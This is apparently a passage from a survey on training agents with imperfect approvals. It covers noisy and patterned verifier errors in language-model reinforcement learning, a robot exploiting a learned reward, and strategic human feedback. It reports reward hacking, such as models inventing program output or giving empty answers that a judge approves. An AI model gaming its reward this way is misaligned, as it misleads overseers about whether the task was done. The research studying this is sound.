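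None of the five flaws would reproduce the permission-prompt results. The stochastic and mistake teachers are as likely to reject a clear success as to approve an equally clear failure, and none of the teachers becomes more lenient after 50 questions. A more realistic simulation would set a and m separately, increase a as the teacher answers more questions, and have the teacher approve the same kinds of hidden failure every time.

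## Why do patterned errors do more harm than random ones?

A teacher who always approves the same hidden failure can have the same error rates as one who makes mistakes at random, but the two may train very different policies because the policy can change how often the first teacher makes mistakes.

An error is *random* if it depends only on whether the result is a goal state. It is *patterned* if it also depends on another feature of the result, such as the camera angle. A patterned false approval is *exploitable* if the policy can learn to cause it.

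If all errors are random and each approval earns a reward of 1, the expected reward of a policy that succeeds in a share q of its attempts is its expected share of approvals, a + Jq. Since a and J are the same for every policy, the policy with the highest success rate also has the highest expected reward, as long as J is positive. With a = m = 0.3, J is 0.4, so a policy that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.66 on average and one that succeeds half the time earns 0.50. Perfect answers would give 0.90 and 0.50. The errors shrink the gap, so the robot needs nearly nine times as many attempts to tell the two policies apart, but the better policy still has the higher expected reward. The same holds if the reward is log g, because a goal model trained on these answers learns to output 0.7 for goal states and 0.3 for everything else.

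With patterned errors, a varies with the policy. If the owner's only mistake is to approve teetering books photographed from the side, and one failure in ten teeters at the start of practice, then a = 0.1 and J = 0.9, which looks excellent. A policy that shelves the book 80% of the time, with the usual mix of failures, earns 0.82. A policy that leaves the book on the front edge every time earns 1, and for that policy a has risen to 1 and J has dropped to 0.

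### What happens as J crosses zero

Rad and colleagues worked out how random errors affect a common way of training language models, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a check gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The training program subtracts the group's average reward, divides by the group's standard deviation σ, and makes answers with positive adjusted scores more likely. On average, a correct answer's adjusted score exceeds a wrong answer's by J/σ. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and η sets the size of each update, then in the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model

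dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction of learning. The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow when the model is nearly always wrong or nearly always right.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, using 10,239 Python problems. Automatic tests, not people, judged the programs, and the researchers reversed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

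| a | m | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change at J = 0 is as sharp as predicted, although the last figure may exaggerate it. A failing model can write answers that are too long, and the program gives these a reward of 0 whether or not they were heading toward a correct solution.

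The theory also predicts that any model with positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, and that errors only delay it. The runs were too short to test this. The prediction no longer holds if training penalizes the model for moving away from the original model, as training often does. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, at a lower accuracy when J is lower.

#### Why false approvals cost more here

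Two rows of the table have J = 0.3, but the model learned less when the errors were false approvals than when they were false rejections. The σ in the formula can explain this. If the model solves 12.8% of problems and a = 0.7, the check approves 74% of all answers, and only 17% of the approved answers are correct. If m = 0.7 instead, the check approves 4% of answers, and all of them are correct. J/σ is about 0.7 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so each update pushes the model toward correct answers more than twice as strongly in the second case.

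Once most answers are correct, the order reverses, because there are then far more correct answers to reject falsely than wrong ones to approve falsely. At 90% accuracy, the same two checks give 1.8 and 0.7. Rad and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how fast the last few errors disappear late in training, but their result favours false approvals. So false approvals do more damage while the learner is a beginner, which is also when the bookshelf robot makes most of its queries about failures.

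### Why studies of noisy checks disagree

Other groups have trained language models with unreliable automatic checks and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. The model's score on the 500 problems of MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Training failed at 50%, where J is 0. But Llama-3.1-8B, another model in the study, collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

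Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the test results of every attempt. When they did this for up to 20% of problems, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with correct results, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These estimates are rough, and the true effect at 20% could be between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

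*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key in which every answer was wrong, and it scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with a correct key. Earlier research had reported a smaller loss from a supposedly wrong key, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of that key's answers were correct.

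#### Different kinds of error

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that accounting for the type of error resolves most of the conflict. Plesner and colleagues drew new random reversals each time a problem came up, so a problem judged wrongly in one round would usually be judged correctly in the next. Zhu and Kang kept the same wrong answers in the key throughout training. Those answers were mistakes the same model had made earlier, so the check accepted the errors the model was already inclined to make. The model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one.

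The harm also depends on how the errors are grouped. When a check reverses its verdict on every answer to a problem, all the adjusted scores change sign. If this happens on a share r of problems, the average update is multiplied by (1 − 2r), so it is weaker but keeps its direction if r is below one half. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, reversing all eight verdicts has no effect, because the scores still don't differ. Reversing just one gives that answer an adjusted score of −2.6 and the others +0.4, so the model updates on the error alone. In the experiments of Plesner and colleagues, reversing 10% of individual attempts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of whole problems lowered it only to 0.891, though this comparison rests on very few runs. Lv and colleagues had expected errors in individual answers to matter less.

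#### What the model already knew

High scores under heavy noise may also be weak evidence of how well a model learns from the noisy labels. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning. It still reached 70.2% on MATH-500. They conclude that Qwen had learned most of the mathematics before this training, and that the reward mainly brought out good habits. Later the score fell because the model kept reconsidering its answer until it ran out of space, so its way of earning approval now competed with solving the problem.

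Some models may have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another study, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama models gained little or got worse. Of the 46 training studies in the review, 44 used a Qwen model, so results for other models could be quite different.

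Training settings explain some of the remaining disagreement. One study in the review found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from random errors, depending on the model. It used a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving away from the original model, but left out the usual limit on the size of each update. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test.

### Errors that a model can trigger

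The clearest comparison of random and patterned errors comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task for which a program can check every answer exactly. Then they added one kind of error at a time to the check and measured the models' true accuracy. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, again with no labels from people:

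| Errors added to the check | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% |
| Approves any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3% |
| Approves any answer containing a certain programming word | 0.6% |

Approving half of all wrong answers at random lowered performance by 3.4 points, whereas approving every answer that contained one particular word destroyed almost all of the model's ability. The same difference appeared in repeated runs and with a much larger model.

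The two words had such different effects because they changed the model's solutions in different ways. A model rewarded for the polite word added it to an otherwise normal solution. It then received full reward whether or not the answer was correct, so the reward no longer favoured correct answers and its accuracy levelled off. With the programming word, the model began writing what looked like a computer program and then made up the program's output. Training rewarded this, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

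Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern, which is the average true score of all answers containing the pattern, after adjusting the scores as GRPO does. A positive value means that answers with the pattern are correct more often than the others. They then trained 51 models, each with a check that approved a different three-word phrase. Phrases that were common from the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly died out before the model could exploit them.

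The damage also depends on how reliably the error occurs. When the check approved the programming word only 80% of the time, the model began to collapse but later recovered, though not to its normal level. At 50%, it didn't exploit the error and learned almost normally. This is probably because correct answers always receive full reward. A model that can learn to be right 85% of the time gains little from a trick that works 80% of the time, and would receive much less reward if it relied on one that works half the time.

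#### Fewer errors can do more harm

A check with a lower error rate at the start can still do more harm. In another test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the check accepted by accepting only those above the true value or only those below it. This check made fewer errors than the two-sided version but produced worse models, probably because the models learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

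Patterned false rejections were much less harmful. In the most extreme case, the check rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. After that, its accuracy rose as usual, but later than it otherwise would have. A policy can get around a patterned false rejection if there is another way to succeed, but it can't learn a category of questions if the check rejects every answer to them.

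Random false rejections sometimes did more harm than false approvals. OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% with a correct check, 87.4% when the check approved half of the model's wrong answers, and 80.0% when it rejected half of the correct ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which false rejections do more harm once most answers are correct. But the Qwen model also became accurate, and it scored 2 points higher with false rejections than with false approvals, so accuracy can't fully explain the difference.

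#### Errors that nobody planted

The researchers chose all of these errors themselves, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false approvals already present in a widely used set of programming tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, these false approvals inflated the training reward by about 8 points but had almost no effect on accuracy, and the model did not exploit them more over 800 steps. So a patterned error can remain harmless if the policy never learns to exploit it.

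Language models used as judges have done worse. In one study in the review, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge approved. In another, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. A short trial run can therefore end before the problem appears.

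### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

A collapse is at least easy to notice, but *CriticHack* describes a robot that became more successful while making one particular kind of mistake more often.

The robot was instructed to open the middle one of several drawers. In simulation, its initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open, and most of the remaining attempts achieved very little. The researchers then trained the policy with a reward from Robometer, a general model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction. The simulator recorded what happened to each drawer, but neither Robometer nor the policy had access to this record.

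For comparison, they trained the same initial policy in the same way on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tried a second learned model, RoboReward-8B. Finally, they ran some of the trained policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 trials in each condition.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
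|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |

All five Robometer runs increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures. The simulator's measure increased successes by at least as much but barely changed the wrong-drawer rate, so the learned reward caused the extra failures, not the task or the training method. On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures differed by 14 points between the two rewards, with a plausible range of about 4 to 25.

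#### Why the usual checks missed it

A developer would probably have trusted this reward, because success was rising and Robometer seemed accurate. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But that average mostly reflected easier cases, since only 17% of the initial failures involved the wrong drawer. Robometer ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 91% for the other failures.

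Robometer's published training method also uses a yes-or-no success test, which ends an attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In attempts at the drawer task, this test accepted 73% of successes and 89% of wrong-drawer failures. If those were the only two outcomes, J would be −0.16. Training with the published method increased wrong-drawer failures by about 11 points, much as before.

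#### Which outcomes become more common

*CriticHack* explains the result with a formula for training that balances reward against a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy under this objective makes each possible attempt τ more or less likely according to its reward r(τ):

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r(τ)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average of all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the formula predicts that both will increase at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

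For a rough calculation, suppose each attempt earns the average for its type and β = 0.5. Success then rises from 17% to 30%, and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, which is close to what happened.

If the penalty is weak, the highest scores matter most. In a study that started from a different policy, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-drawer failures. In some runs of a simpler training method, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, success became less common, and wrong-drawer failures came to dominate.

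The researchers also used the rule to make predictions before training. A second robot had to stack a red cube on a block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so it mostly stacked the decoy in place of the correct cube, and the relevant comparison was between those two outcomes. In one arrangement of the cubes, Robometer scored decoy stacks at 0.67 and correct stacks at 0.55. The rule predicted that decoy stacks would increase in that arrangement but not in the other two. Training increased decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and eliminated them in the others. The researchers compared the rule with full training in nine studies. Its prediction was correct in all nine, and they had made seven of those predictions in advance.

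The rule makes a practical test possible before any training. Someone sorts a few hundred of the initial policy's attempts by type of failure and checks whether any type scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Without a simulator, a person can sort them by watching videos, which is far less work than judging the 5,040 attempts in each training run.

#### Repairing the reward

Training more gently only slowed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Removing the part of the score that came from moving the wrong object worked. After each attempt, the program copied the state of the simulation, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, and redrew the video frames. Robometer then scored the new frames. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer back in its starting position, so the attempt seemed to have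 achieved nothing.

The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts. After training, success in simulation was 31.3% and wrong-drawer failures were 16.0%, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. On the real robot, success was 18.3% and wrong-drawer failures were 10.8%. In the cube arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot never stacked the decoy.

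Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the change of position. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

The repair needs a simulator in which a program can move objects back, although the resulting policy can then run on a real robot. It also covers only one kind of error, and would not help with the teetering book, because the book is the object named in the instruction.

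### What this means for human approvals

The labels in all of these training experiments came from programs, often with errors added on purpose, and from learned models, rather than from people approving or rejecting results. The closest evidence on human mistakes is a second experiment by Zhu and Kang, on turning questions into database queries. The researchers checked 600 reference queries written by people and had to correct 62% of them. Models trained on the originals were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected versions. But the people who wrote the queries were producing answers for a dataset, not judging what an agent had done.

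Human approvals probably cause similar problems, because people's errors are often patterned. For example, programmers miss defects that their checks can't reveal, and people have approved a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. But unlike a frozen reward model, a person may become suspicious and check more closely when every result starts to look alike.

A person's false approvals may also be less consistent than a program's, which should make them harder to exploit. But a goal model can remove this protection. If the owner approves teetering books 90% of the time, the goal model will learn to rate them at about 0.9. A robot that receives full reward whenever the rating exceeds 0.85 will receive it for every teetering book, including the ones the owner would have rejected.

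## What if people shape their answers on purpose?

An owner who approves a near miss to encourage the bookshelf robot is trying to help. But if two people share the robot and disagree about how to arrange the shelf, each may shape their answers to steer it toward their own arrangement.

A robot can cope with encouragement by learning how its owner teaches. This helps much less when a person has a conflict of interest, because someone who gains by misleading the robot about the shelf may also gain by misleading it about how they teach.

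### Praise that depends on past performance

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise and treats).

The researchers programmed the dog's moves in advance. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, some saw an alright dog that took a safe detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. For the first step of that round, trainers gave an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. People praised the same step only when it improved on the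 dog's earlier behavior.

This contradicts an assumption of the label-counting method of Griffith and colleagues, that a label depends only on the action and the situation. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning researchers call the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is what it can expect if it follows its usual policy now as well. Suppose dropping the book is worth 0, leaving it halfway out of the slot is worth 0.5 and shelving it properly is worth 1. For a robot that nearly always drops the book, V is about 0, so leaving it halfway out has an advantage of about +0.5. Once the robot nearly always shelves the book, V is about 1 and the same action has an advantage of about −0.5. Shelving the book then has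 an advantage of about 0, which fits how people stop praising what has become routine.

Their algorithm, COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), applies the feedback f directly to the policy:

change in θ = α f ∇ log π(a|s)

θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action *a* more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback matches the advantage on average, the policy converges to one that no small change would improve.

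One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. An older method called TAMER, which treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward, learned only the three simplest. Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer rewarded the TAMER robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it once for this. That single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the robot's estimate of the reward for staying. A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), extended COACH to learn behaviours in the game Minecraft from raw pixels.

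### Going in circles for praise

An agent that adds up praise as if it were reward may never finish its task. Suppose the robot is two steps from the shelf. The owner gives +1 for each step toward it and −0.5 for each step away, and the attempt ends when the robot arrives. Going straight there earns 2. Stepping forward and back earns 0.5 per pair of steps, or 25 after 100 steps. A robot that maximises the total will therefore keep stepping back and forth.

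An agent gains nothing from the loop if a step away is punished at least as much as a step forward is rewarded. People don't reliably balance their feedback like this. Ho and others asked in 2015 whether people use rewards and punishments as reinforcement or as communication. MacGlashan and colleagues cite this and earlier work as showing that treating human feedback as reward often creates "positive reward cycles" like the one above. That supports the communication view, since a person who meant praise as something to collect would have no reason to reward a loop.

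An owner would presumably stop praising the robot after a few laps, but a reward model trained on the earlier praise would keep assigning high rewards to them, so a robot practising on its own could keep circling.

### What silence means

People also communicate by not answering. Some dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and otherwise do nothing, using the missing treat as a "no".

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model this with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right, and stays silent with probability μ₋ after one that seems wrong. The probability of silence is then

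- after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

With ε = 0.1, and with 0.1 and 0.9 as the low and high rates of silence, the same silence can count for or against an action:

| Trainer | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Effect of silence on the odds that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 18% | 82% | divides them by 4.6 |
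| Mostly punishes | 82% | 18% | multiplies them by 4.6 |
| Does both | 10% | 10% | none |

An agent that mistakes a trainer who rewards for one who punishes gets the odds wrong by a factor of about 21 each time the trainer is silent. Assuming that the trainer both rewards and punishes is safer, but the agent then learns nothing from silence.

In two studies with volunteers, some from dog-training forums, trainers mostly rewarded in 125 sessions, both rewarded and punished in 93, mostly punished in 6 and rarely responded in 3. Paid online workers, by contrast, both rewarded and punished in about 86% of sessions, and the share was similar whether the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. A designer therefore can't safely assume that everyone uses the same strategy.

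The I-SABL algorithm infers the trainer's strategy during training. Once explicit answers have shown which action is right in some situations, it can estimate how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions in those situations. It uses these estimates to interpret silence in other situations. Loftin et al. (2014) found in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that I-SABL and a version with a preset strategy both learned a simple task faster than algorithms that treat feedback as numbers.

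The same question arises for robots that ask for approval. Zhang and colleagues' candy-pushing system provisionally treats an unconfirmed success as a failure. That is reasonable if people usually confirm successes, but wrong if they speak up only about problems.

### Is the person teaching or just acting?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it can be riskier for a robot to assume that a person is teaching it than to assume that they are not. They call a person *literal* if they just pursue the goal, and *pedagogic* if they choose their behaviour to inform a robot that takes them literally. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

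Suppose a robot has to learn whether it is allowed to walk on the grass, and starts out treating yes and no as equally likely. It watches a person who could cross the grass or take an equally good paved path. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If it isn't allowed, both take the path.

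When the person takes the path, a literal robot puts the probability that grass is allowed at 1/3. A pedagogic robot puts it at 0, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if it were allowed. If the person wasn't teaching, the pedagogic robot may have ruled out the truth, which is a worse error than the literal robot being less sure than it could be when the person was teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove a general version for any task in which the person and the robot want the same outcome:

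pedagogic robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, pedagogic person ≥ literal robot, literal person ≥ pedagogic robot, literal person

The left inequality holds because a pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The middle one holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't. The last holds because a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. So a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't.

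They checked this on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person walked through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous, and the robot had to infer which were dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own walk, while others also earned the points of a learner who would watch it. As predicted, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with people who were teaching. Unexpectedly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, though the difference could be chance.

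People don't all teach in the way the pedagogic model assumes, but this explains only part of the gap. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help. A model can predict what people usually do and still distinguish poorly between the goals behind it.

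The proof assumes that teaching leaves the literal robot no worse off. That assumption fails for the circling robot, which got into trouble by taking praise at face value. An owner who praises every step toward the shelf means to help, but makes things worse if the robot adds up the praise. Assuming that people answer literally is therefore safer only when they understand roughly how the robot learns from them. Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on making robots easier to teach.

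### Credit for getting close

People may also approve a state because it is likely to lead to success. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how giving states even a little credit for this can ruin a policy. They distinguish a state's *reward*, how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which also includes what is likely to follow.

Their example has three states, which the bookshelf robot can illustrate:

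1. It waits for a book, at a reward of 0 per step. A book arrives with probability 1/100 at each step, so the average wait is 100 steps.
2. It holds the book in front of an empty slot, at a reward of −1 because this takes effort. It can stay there or go on.
3. It has shelved the book, for a reward of 20, and then returns to waiting.

A robot that shelves every book takes about 102 steps per cycle and earns 20 − 1 = 19, an average of 0.19 per step. Suppose the owner likes to see the book in front of the slot, and the robot learns a reward of 1 for that state instead of −1. This is only a twentieth of the reward for a shelved book.

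| What the robot does | Average learned reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Shelves every book | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Holds the first book forever | 1 | −1 |

A robot that maximises the learned reward holds the first book forever, which is the worst possible policy by the owner's standards. Any credit above 20/101, or about 0.2, causes this. That threshold depends heavily on the waiting time. If a new book arrived every 15 steps on average, the credit would have to exceed 1.25, so the robot in the table would keep shelving books.

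So the danger is greatest when the robot can rarely repeat the real success but can stay in a promising state indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this small example, but they expect the problem to occur more widely.

They also show how training can produce such credit. The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the method counts those prospects as reward for the states in the clip. When the clips are single steps and the data are plentiful, the learned reward equals the value function, apart from a constant. In the example, the robot then gets stuck even if a shelved book is worth only slightly more than the effort of holding it.

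In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives a real case from the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on people's comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there.

Van Roy also describes a possible remedy, which scores a clip by

r(s₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The program learns the reward r and the value V separately from people's choices, so it can attribute how promising the last state looks to V and train the policy on r. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and that even a small remaining mixture can do damage. HuGE, the exploration method of Torne and colleagues, avoids the problem by using judgments of closeness only to influence where its robot explores. Asking people whether the book is on the shelf, instead of whether the robot is doing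 well, should also help if they answer the question as asked.

### Allowing for what the robot can do

How promising a state is depends on who has to finish the task. Suppose a robot can take a short road along a cliff, worth 10 if it arrives and −100 if it falls, or a long safe road worth 6. A judge who assumes the robot drives perfectly prefers the cliff road. But if the robot falls one time in five, the cliff road is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so the judge should choose the safe one.

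*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* recommends telling judges about the agent's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour before they answer and updating what they see as training continues. In its human study, showing people a single video beforehand significantly changed their preferences. The video has to be representative, because a developer could use the same method to hide the agent's failures.

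This advice suits judgments of plans and unfinished attempts. A judge who makes the same allowance for a finished result gives the robot a false approval, for example by approving when the book is on the floor instead of the shelf because the task was hard for the robot.

### When judges want different things

These teachers all want the robot to succeed at the same task. If people disagree about the task and the robot averages their answers, a person can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three people want the robot to leave 10, 20 and 30 centimetres of room at the end of the shelf. Their honest answers average 20, but if the person who wants 30 says 60, the average rises to 30.

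*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone lies about something they don't care about. In a version with a shared robot, Ana cares only about speed and Ben only about quiet. Setting A scores 1/2 on both, while setting B scores 3/4 on speed and 0 on quiet. The robot chooses the setting with the highest total score.

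| | Ana's benefit from A | Ben's benefit from A | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is honest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Ana claims to dislike quiet as much as she likes speed | 0 (as reported) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

By lying, Ana gets setting B and raises her benefit from 1/2 to 3/4, while Ben's drops from 1/2 to 0. The researchers also construct a case in which one person makes the outcome almost worthless for a group of any size. That person claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values and that only their favourite option has.

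#### Do yes-or-no answers prevent this?

People can't overstate how much they care when they can only answer yes or no. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that an honest answer is then each person's best choice if the system settles each question separately and an extra vote for one side never makes that side less likely to win. Researchers call such a rule *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

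But a robot that chooses the result with the highest approval doesn't settle each question separately. Suppose three owners all find upright books acceptable, and two of them also accept flat stacks. The robot stands the books upright, because three owners approve of that and only two approve of stacks. An owner who accepts both but prefers stacks can reject the upright books despite finding them acceptable. The two arrangements then tie, and if the robot breaks ties at random, this owner gets stacks half the time instead of never.

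This difference may explain why researchers disagree about ordinary training on pooled labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues find it strategyproof in an idealised case where everyone always chooses the option they prefer, the training questions match those in use, and the model reproduces the vote shares, so that an answer preferred by 60% of people is given 60% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work in which annotators have reasons to misreport. In that work, training amounts to a Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others. If the policy always picks the highest-scoring option, people can help their favourite by marking down its closest rival.

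### The price of honest answers

A designer can remove the incentive to lie by giving up some of the benefit to the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. If more than two outcomes are possible and the rule involves no chance, the rule can be strategyproof only if one fixed person decides. Suppose there are ten people, and the one who decides has a favorite option worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. A second option is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The rule picks the first option, for a total of about 1, when the second would have given nearly 10. The researchers extend the result to rules that involve chance.

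The loss can be much smaller if the designer knows more about the task. In the shelf-space example, the robot could use the median (the middle answer) instead of the average. The person who wants 30 centimetres then gains nothing by saying 60, because the middle answer is still 20. Kleine Buening and colleagues build a method on this idea. It estimates how much each person cares about each feature, takes the median of these estimates for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about what remains uncertain.

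The method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can change which side of zero a median falls on. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of answers per person, so four times as many answers halve it. The questions each person is asked must also cover all the behaviour that a lie could lead to, not only good behaviour. The robot must also be able to adjust each feature independently. Ana and Ben's robot can't, because its two settings tie speed to quiet.

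Under another strategyproof rule, the robot picks a person at random for each question and does what that person wants. Like the median, this rule ignores how strongly people feel. If an option would give nine people a gain of 1 each and the tenth person a loss of 100, the robot chooses it nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the worst-case loss from this rule has no upper limit.

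They then calculated the loss for people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In all four, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible total. Small groups with strong feelings rarely faced large majorities with weak ones, and for kidneys and food, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered rather than which way to decide. But both the rule and the policy with the highest total would have left some of the 2,387 people who had rated chatbot responses worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The calculations used preferences estimated from people's choices, so they can't show how often people would lie if lying could benefit them.

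#### Paying for honesty

Payments can also make lying unprofitable. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism to preference feedback. Each person pays for the loss their report causes the others. Ana's lie leaves Ben worse off by 1/2, so she would pay 1/2 to gain 1/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications, and a household seems unlikely to charge its members for their answers to a robot.

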